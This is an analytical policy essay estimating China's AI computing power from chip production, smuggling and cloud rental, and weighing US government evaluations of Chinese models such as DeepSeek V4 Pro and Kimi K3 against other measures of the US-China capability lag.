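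Analysts who start from the number of silicon wafers a factory can process must also guess its yield, the share of dies that work. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that a factory with a 70 percent yield on small phone chips would have a yield of only 12 percent on very large AI dies. This is probably why Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has dies of about 400 square millimetres, compared with 665 for the 910C. At the same defect rate, the smaller dies would double the yield from about 18 to 35 percent, so an analyst who missed the change would underestimate production by half.

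Stockpiles probably explain much of the difference between Kessler and the others. In October 2025 the research company TechInsights took apart a 910C and found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Kessler's figure of 200,000 may have been reasonable if Kessler meant what Chinese factories could make without those parts, but as a forecast of Huawei's 2025 production it now looks about four times too low. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) cited IDC's finding that Chinese companies had 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and that about half of those sales were Huawei's.

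The stockpile will not last. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly, and Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, and divides them by where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Number |
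|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of these chips contain Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI therefore expects memory to limit Huawei's production for the next few years. SemiAnalysis had likewise forecast that the factories of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would stop being the bottleneck. Chan instead considers the shortage of advanced factories the main problem. The two views lead to different forecasts, because China may find it easier to smuggle memory than the large machines a chip factory needs.

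### Chips rented abroad

Rented computing is the largest flow in Zakaria's table and the least certain. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips, even those that Nvidia may not sell to China. Zakaria started with the data centres that Chinese companies are known to use, above all a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He added ranges for projects in other countries and a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The four big American cloud companies would not tell him what share of their computing serves Chinese customers.

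Another article, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a rough upper limit. It starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts those that went to China, to companies without a cloud business and to American AI developers. That leaves about 9 million for anyone to rent, nine times Zakaria's estimate of what Chinese companies use.

Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on these chips, arguing that data takes too long to travel between China and the data centres. A reader replied that Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right that distance is a minor problem, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another rather than with China. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March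 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models there and bring them home.

Chinese companies can rent chips located in other countries, which a search of China would miss. The most direct check would be to make cloud companies identify their customers and report large users, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. A Chinese company could still rent through a subsidiary or a local partner, so the cloud companies would have to find out who owned their customers.

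### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Analysts convert a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its maximum speed by that of an H100, which can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. By this measure, an H800 counts as 1 and an H20 as about 0.15. The estimate that DeepSeek's 50,000 chips equal 29,000 H100s counted each H20 as 0.3. Using 0.15 would lower it to about 24,500. Huawei's 910C has no suitable 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds. By Zakaria's figures, the older 910B counts as about 0.34 and the 910C as 0.77.

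Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents can widen the gap between two estimates. Suppose Huawei made 200,000 chips in 2025, all of them 910Bs. Multiplying by 0.34 gives 68,000 H100-equivalents. If it made a million chips, all of them 910Cs, multiplying by 0.77 gives 770,000. The second count is five times the first, but the computing power is about eleven times as great. Huawei actually made both models, so the first total would be higher and the second lower.

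Zakaria's range for the whole country runs roughly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. That is wider than it needs to be, because the four estimates are unlikely to all be far too low or all be far too high. If their errors are independent, the 90 percent range is roughly 2.2 to 4 million. But the errors may be related. For example, tighter export rules give Chinese companies a reason both to smuggle more and to rent more.

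Two other estimates are close to the middle figure. Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk the next day, estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also got about 2.8 million. He had not seen Zakaria's number, but he admits to a lot of guesswork, so some of the agreement may be luck. A reader also pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million total for Zakaria's three flows inside China. If it means 8-bit operations, it equals about 800,000.

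Even a correct total is only a rough guide to what the chips can do. The H20 has unusually fast memory and may be better than an H100 at answering users' questions, though it is much worse for training. Huawei's chips probably perform below their rating because the software for them is immature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Nvidia won't repair smuggled chips, and Zakaria's total includes chips that have since burned out.

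### Satellites, electricity and chips that report their location

Analysts can also look for the data centres where the chips run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite photographs to track a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 one new building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane stood over it, so the analysts did not count it as running. By May the fans were blurred by motion and cars were parked outside, so they added it to the total. They estimated the building's power from its cooling equipment and its computing power from the efficiency of the chips they believed were inside.

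By August the site had an estimated 170 megawatts for computing and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each. Its computing power is 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. The estimate depends mainly on the assumed type of chip. If the buildings held smuggled Nvidia chips that needed half as much power for the same computing, the site would have twice the computing power and look the same from above. The estimate also relies on a report that 76 percent of the server racks in the area were in use.

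Satellites are good at finding large new sites, as they were with missile complexes in 1961, but they are much less useful for finding chips spread across hundreds of ordinary data centres. A government could also run the cooling fans of a half-empty building to look stronger, or put its chips in an old factory to look weaker. Researchers at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower limit because the data include only verified systems.

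National electricity statistics don't help much. At 2.1 kilowatts each, as at Horinger, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China would need less than 4 gigawatts, under 1 percent of the generating capacity China added in 2024. Power records for a single site would be far more informative, but foreigners can't normally get them.

To help detect smuggled chips, Grunewald and Fist want Nvidia and other designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. One possible method is to time how long the chip takes to reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. A chip that replied in two milliseconds would have to be within 200 kilometres of the server. The reply would have to be produced using a secret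 key stored in the chip, so that another machine could not answer for it.

Location checks would be better than the inspections that smugglers have learned to fool. Allen told Congress that before an inspection, smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines. To evade location checks, they would need to extract a chip's key or keep the chip offline. If a chip stopped replying, that would show something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone. Location checks also could not detect Huawei's chips, or show that a Chinese company was using an Nvidia chip in Malaysia if the chip was where its owner said it was.

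### One count, opposite conclusions

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ widely depending on what they count. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. It also estimates from customs data that about 10 percent of the computing power produced since 2022 ended up in China. Zakaria's 14 percent also includes chips that Chinese companies rent but do not own. Someone could cite the 5 percent figure to argue that the controls work or the 14 percent figure to argue that they leak.

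Both sides of the debate over export controls have also cited estimates of Huawei's production. In its report to the US government, Nvidia warned that Huawei's production would soar if Nvidia stayed out of China, and argued that Huawei could "satisfy global AI chip demand". In the report, it did not mention how much weaker Huawei's chips were. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a former official who helped design the controls, used a similar production figure to argue that the controls were holding China back and should stay. He calculated that if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, they would have only 5.3 percent of the processing power of Nvidia's output that year.

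Officials' estimates of Huawei's chip output rose sharply in six months. In June 2025 the Commerce Department expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 chips that year. By December, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Tom's Hardware, White House officials had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, which helped persuade them to allow H200 sales. The December estimate now looks too high. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, and 1.5 million chips of all kinds. Three days after the Bloomberg report, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to dispute the estimate and ask for a briefing on the evidence.

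Smuggling figures can just as easily support opposite policies. Grunewald and Fist conclude from theirs that the controls are not working as intended, and call for more money to enforce them. An opponent of the controls could accept the same figures and conclude that the controls can't be enforced.

The policy question is how many chips China would have had without the controls, which a count of its chips can't show. According to CFR, if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, it would supply more computing power than Chinese factories could make until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That is a strong argument that the controls limit China now. Chan accepts that they do, but thinks they have also pushed Beijing and Chinese companies to build a chip industry that could eventually do without American technology. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei, using only Chinese memory,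 will make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei makes several times more than that without smuggled parts, Chan's long-term concern will look much stronger.

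## The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

Analysts who count China's chips still have to guess how good the resulting models are, but they can test an open-weight model directly. DeepSeek released its V4 models on 24 April 2026, and commentators immediately used them as evidence in the debate over export controls. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire argued that V4 showed the controls were working and the American lead was holding at roughly seven months, and that closing loopholes would stretch the lead to years. His evidence was DeepSeek's own test results and earlier estimates of the lag.

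A week later, the US government published its own test of V4 Pro, the larger of the two V4 models. CAISI (2026) found that it was the most capable Chinese model the centre had evaluated, but about eight months behind the frontier.

### Nine tests in five domains

CAISI used nine benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, from five domains. The cybersecurity benchmark has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model typically has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. In SWE-Bench Verified, one of the two software benchmarks, the model has to fix real faults that users reported in popular open-source programs. In the other, PortBench, it has to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. The two science benchmarks go up to doctoral level, and the three mathematics benchmarks draw on competitions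 for advanced high-school students. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning benchmark, need only the basic concepts that children typically acquire before age four.

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are held-out benchmarks, meaning their questions are not public. A model could score well on a public test by remembering answers, because its training data may include them by accident or because the developer trained on them deliberately. CAISI wrote PortBench itself. The ARC Prize Foundation holds the 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks and calls them "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them.

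Models work on the software and cyber tasks as agents, running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. An agent with more steps usually solves more tasks, so CAISI gave every model the same budget of 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and the cyber challenges and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a later Chinese model, lists the token weights. Each token the model writes counts in full, and each new token it reads counts as 23 percent of one. CAISI then adds 2 percent of everything the model reads, including the text it rereads at each step. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens and read 20 million, 1 million of them new, would use 930,000 weighted tokens.

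CAISI ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings on Nvidia H200 and B200 chips in the cloud, so DeepSeek couldn't see the questions or swap in a better model during the test.

As a control, CAISI ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and got 90 percent. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) had reported 90.1 percent. A serious mistake in setting up the model would probably have lowered CAISI's score. But the control is weaker evidence that the setup was right for the long agent tasks, because a model answers a GPQA question in one go.

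### From test scores to one measure of ability

To combine the nine results, CAISI used an approach from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, and it assumes that the chance of success depends on only two numbers:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. When ability is one unit higher than difficulty, it succeeds 73 percent of the time.

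The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

CAISI scores ability in points, and a model with 200 more points than another has about three times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260, and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times the odds (3^2.3, since 460 ÷ 200 = 2.3). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 to 1, so it would succeed about 93 percent of the time (12.5 ÷ 13.5). In July CAISI described the scale as tenfold odds per 400 points, which makes the ratio about 14 but still gives 93 percent.

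A 12.5-fold difference in odds can look small in an average score. Suppose a test has three tasks, which V4 Pro solves 99, 50 and 1 percent of the time. With 12.5 times the odds on each, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99.9, 93 and 11 percent of the time. V4 Pro would average 50 percent and GPT-5.5 68 percent, because their success rates differ much less on the easy and hard tasks than on the middle one.

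CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. As with Ho and colleagues' scale, models don't all need to take the same tests. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain.

### Reading a lag off the trend line

CAISI then plotted each country's frontier models by release date and ability. Under its July report's definition, a model is frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI fitted a straight line to each country's points, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to reason at length before answering.

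An analyst finds a Chinese model's lag by moving left from its point on the chart to the American line and counting the months between the two dates. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

If GPT-5 was at about 800 points in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 in April 2026, the top American score rose by roughly 58 points a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points, equal to about half a month of progress at that rate. That margin covers chance variation in the results but not the choice of tests. A set of tests that raised V4 Pro's score by 100 points would shorten the estimated lag by almost two months.

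### Where V4 Pro fell behind

The table shows CAISI's figures for the percentage of tasks solved on seven of the nine benchmarks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap OpenAI model.

| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
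| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Ability in points | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro was close to the American models in mathematics and science, and slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on several of those tests. The mathematics tests have become too easy to separate the leading models, which all score above 90 percent. V4 Pro was more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on the last three benchmarks.

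V4 Pro's fall from 74 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified to 44 percent on the held-out PortBench doesn't show that DeepSeek trained on the public test. GPT-5.4 mini fell about as far, from 73 to 41, so PortBench may simply be harder for weaker models, whichever country they come from. V4 Pro was also far behind on the cyber test, even though that test is public. Held-out tests are still valuable because a developer can't have prepared for them.

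The uneven results also cast doubt on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. If GPT-5.5 had 12 times V4 Pro's odds of success on every task, it would have scored almost 100 percent on PUMaC, where the two tied. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, found a similar problem in a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They fitted an item response model to the results of 1,000 open-weight models and found that the overall score mainly measured how well models recall facts. Using that score to pick the 50 best models for scientific reasoning would miss about 22 percent of them. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, also argues that a single "distance" between open and closed models hides which abilities they have.

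### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek's published scores suggest a much shorter lag. CAISI wrote that on the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model scored 80.6 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, against 80.8 for Opus 4.6, and did better than both Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

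DeepSeek described V4 Pro less favorably in its text than in its table. It wrote that the model's reasoning fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested a lag of roughly three to six months. The table also includes some weak results. On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 38 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61 percent. DeepSeek never claimed the two-month figure, which is CAISI's reading of its data.

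CAISI illustrated the disagreement with a chart that sets DeepSeek's chosen tests beside tests from CAISI's own suite. The chart includes only the CAISI tests on which V4 Pro lagged, so it exaggerates the contrast. The eight-month estimate doesn't have this problem because it uses all nine benchmarks.

### Objections to the test

Much of the criticism concerns the three benchmarks with wide gaps. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter post on open models, argue that these benchmarks account for the large difference in points. CAISI ran only part of the cyber benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. It scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, and outsiders cannot see PortBench.

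Each domain has equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counts for a fifth of the result, as much as all three mathematics tests together. The cyber benchmark counts for another fifth and PortBench for a tenth, so these three of the nine tests make up half the result.

CAISI's earlier results support the critics on this point. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for GPT-5, the model it later judged similar to V4 Pro. V4 Pro scored higher on every test I can match with confidence. It led by 74 percent to 63 on SWE-Bench Verified, and by 96 to 92 and 97 to 92 on two mathematics tests. CAISI may have changed its settings since December, but if it did not, its judgment that the two models are similar must rest on the harder tests.

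That doesn't make the result wrong. Tests on which every model scores 95 percent are the least informative, and an official worried about cyberattacks or automated programming has good reason to care more about the hard ones. The points Brand and Lambert raise also have fairly good answers. Item response theory is designed to handle models that have taken only some of the questions, although a smaller sample makes the estimate less certain. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 the same way for every model. With 120 tasks, chance could move V4 Pro's 46 percent by about nine points in either direction, much less than the gap between its score and GPT-5.5's.

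The privacy of PortBench is harder to resolve, because publishing the tasks would let other researchers check them but would also let developers train on them. CAISI plans to release a detailed description, which would help outsiders judge whether the tasks are sensible but not whether CAISI scored them correctly. An allied government's testers could rerun the benchmark under the same secrecy. ARC-AGI-2 provides a partial check, since an independent foundation wrote the questions and V4 Pro was about as far behind there as on PortBench.

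Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI used one simple agent setup for every model. Developers train their models to work inside particular programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which give the model tools and manage its work, and a model may do much worse outside them. They point out that tests like these suggest models cannot yet move a large program to another programming language, even though developers had just done this with Bun, a widely used programming tool, changing a million lines of code.

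Some evidence suggests that the setup matters, and that it may have lowered V4 Pro's scores more than its rivals'. DeepSeek's own SWE-Bench Verified score for V4 Pro was almost seven points higher than CAISI's, while their scores for Opus 4.6 differed by about two points. In July CAISI used a mathematics prompt from the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2 and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. But letting each developer choose the setup would make it harder to tell a better model from better software around it, and the American models might gain more. Brand thinks open models are close to closed ones, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

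Some critics distrust CAISI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says it "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

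It isn't obvious which way such a bias would push the number. A long lag suggests that the controls work, but a short one helps anyone who wants more money or tighter rules. CAISI has also published results that don't flatter American companies. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

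CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. This is an important safeguard, because anyone free to choose among dozens of tests afterwards could produce almost any lag. It would be stronger if CAISI published the list and weights before each evaluation, so that outsiders didn't have to take its word. The three tests with the widest gaps were all absent from the results it published in December. CAISI had a good reason to add harder tests, since seven models had all scored between 85 and 91 percent on MMLU-Pro, one of the old ones.

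The Decoder also disputes CAISI's finding that the gap is widening, because an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. V4 Pro was the newest point on CAISI's line for Chinese models, so a low score for that one model would tilt the line downwards and make the gap appear to grow, which is too little support for a claim about the speed of progress.

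### Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

CAISI published reports on two other Chinese models, whose lags are harder to compare than they look. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, and did not estimate its lag in months. Kimi scored 93 percent on a mathematics test and GPT-5 scored 92, but on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, Kimi scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 74.

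Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a lag of about six months overall and four in cybersecurity. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent.

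An official who saw only the headlines might conclude that China had cut its lag from eight months to six in less than two months. But GLM-5.2 was barely better than V4 Pro on most of the tests they shared:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| PortBench | 43.8 | 41.7 |
| FrontierScience | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (estimated) | 39.3 |

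Only the cyber score was clearly higher, and CAISI had also changed the test suite. The July table omitted ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst results, and added a new cyber benchmark called ExploitBench. Much of the apparent two-month gain may therefore have come from the change of tests. To measure the gain properly, CAISI would have to score both models on the same tests and measure both lags against the same line.

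In all three reports, the Chinese model was close to the American ones on mathematics and science questions but well behind them on long software or cyber tasks. This pattern is more useful than a single figure for the lag.

Results like these also go out of date quickly. In September DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its new small model solved 74.2 percent of the tasks in Deep-SWE, another software test, up from 54.4 percent for the previous version. The new score was just above those it gave for Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek chose and ran these tests itself, so the results, like its April figures, are no substitute for held-out tests.

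### Models and uses that testers cannot see

CAISI's May comparison covers publicly released models, and companies in both countries may hold better ones. The lag between released models equals the lag between the best models only if both sides wait equally long before release. If American companies release a model five months after finishing it and Chinese companies two months after, a lag of eight months between releases would mean a lag of eleven months between finished models. If the Chinese companies waited longer than the American ones, the true lag would be shorter than eight months.

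CAISI could narrow this uncertainty for American models, because companies can give it early or special access. For its July report, it tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. It has no such access to models that Chinese companies keep private. Even available models can be awkward to test. CAISI and the UK AISI ran only selected cyber tests on Moonshot's later Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

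Testers also measure what one copy of a model can do when it has all the chips it needs. McGuire noted that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers. A country with a slightly weaker model and ten times the computing power might get more work out of AI than its rival, and PortBench scores would not show this.

Military use is even harder to test. China's armed forces could train an open-weight model further on their own data and connect it to their own systems, while testers would have only the public version. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Its report has an annex on Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Investigators would have to look for contracts, staff and customers to establish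 a connection between the two, because running a model does not show who else uses it.

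## Kimi K3 and the claim that the American lead was gone, July 2026

On 1 May 2026 CAISI estimated that China's best model was about eight months behind the American frontier. Eleven weeks later the Beijing company Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3, and some American journalists and officials argued that the American lead was gone or in danger. The American and British governments tested K3 within a week. The people who raised the alarm and the officials who used the test to calm it both claimed more than their evidence supported.

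### Eleven days in July

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on Thursday 16 July. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. Customers could use K3 immediately through Moonshot's website and paid service, and the company promised to release the weights by 27 July. Willison (2026) noted the same day that, in Moonshot's own results, K3 was mostly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but behind two newer American models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

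On 17 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened with the sentence "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." Its evidence was K3's price and its place in two rankings. But according to the next sentence, K3 had caught up to models that had defined the American frontier "just weeks ago", which would still leave the United States a few weeks ahead. The Washington Examiner's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, published the same day, was more careful, placing K3 behind the two leading American models overall and first only in front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see.

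David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, also responded that Friday. In posts quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he called K3's results "concerning". He complained that America was hampering itself with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race."

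*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, reported that by 22 July the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The article also covered a new model from Alibaba, which owns the newspaper. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that in the same week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property and Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying".

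The two governments published the results of their test of K3's hacking ability on 23 July, and K3 performed far below the best American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited this as proof of American leadership. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, as promised.

### What the rankings measured

Moonshot published K3's scores on 35 benchmarks that it chose itself. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12. The 19 wins are weak evidence that K3 is better than Sol, because if the two were equally good and each benchmark were a coin toss, K3 would win at least 19 about 37 percent of the time.

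The choice of tests matters more than the count. Twelve tested vision, 12 tested work as an agent, eight tested coding, and three tested knowledge and reasoning. Moonshot included no tests of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and little difficult mathematics. K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, when Epoch AI ran it on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

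Axios relied mainly on Arena, a site where a user types a request, two unnamed models respond, and the user votes for the better response. Arena combines the votes into rankings, and K3 came first in the one for front-end coding. Votes are a reasonable way to judge whether a web page looks good and its buttons work, since users can see both, but a poor way to judge whether the code behind it is secure or whether an answer to a hard scientific question is correct. A ranking also doesn't show the margin, so a model can come first even if users prefer it only 52 times in 100.

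Axios reported that K3 had passed Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking. Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship 37 days before K3's launch, so the ranking was evidence that K3 had overtaken the previous American flagship.

Axios also compared K3 with Opus 4.8 on price, reporting that K3 cost 40 percent less. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Willison quotes, found that a typical task cost $0.94 with K3 and $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so K3 was only about 10 percent cheaper than the newer and stronger American model.

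Artificial Analysis also combines many tests into a single index, on which K3 came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the index, so it is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. K3 was therefore close to the American leaders in the work that many customers pay for, and first in one part of it. That was impressive, but Axios extended the result to all of "advanced AI". It also set K3's rankings beside CAISI's eight-month estimate and suggested that the American lead had collapsed. CAISI had compared models on nine tests, two of them held-out. Nobody had yet run K3 on those nine tests, so the apparent collapse could have come entirely from the change of measure.

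### The government's cyber test

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. A model receives one of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its choice on the target's machine.

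Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a study of cyberattack ability, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20. Chance could not plausibly explain this difference.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, but the best American models succeeded six or seven times in ten.

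These results show an American lead in hacking, but they can't show a lead in AI generally, and UK AISI and CAISI did not claim that they did. Both called the work preliminary and said Moonshot's hosting had limited them to selected tests. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability depended on ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

An official who cited the test as proof of leadership would also have missed how quickly Chinese models were improving. GLM-5.2, released a month before K3, scored 24.4 percent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on the simulated network.

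The comparison also left out the effect of safeguards, which matters to people who defend networks. As in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which the public cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal could get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. Still, the simulated network had no active defenders, so completing it once does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

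### One model, six lags

The assessment includes a chart of cyber ability over time but gives no lag in months. In Froman and McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview published on 31 July, McGuire nevertheless said the assessment had concluded that K3 was closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. He may have estimated this from the chart.

Other analysts got very different numbers for K3. scaling01 used two methods. One finds the American models that scored just above and just below K3 and counts the months since their release. The other fits a trend line for each country, as CAISI does. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts from the day a closed model first matched K3's score to the day Moonshot released K3's weights. It uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale.

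| Measure | Method | K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's main index | Nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis's main index | Trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis's Progress Index | First closed model to match K3 | 95 days |
| Epoch AI's index | Nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch AI's index | Trend lines | 6.1 months |
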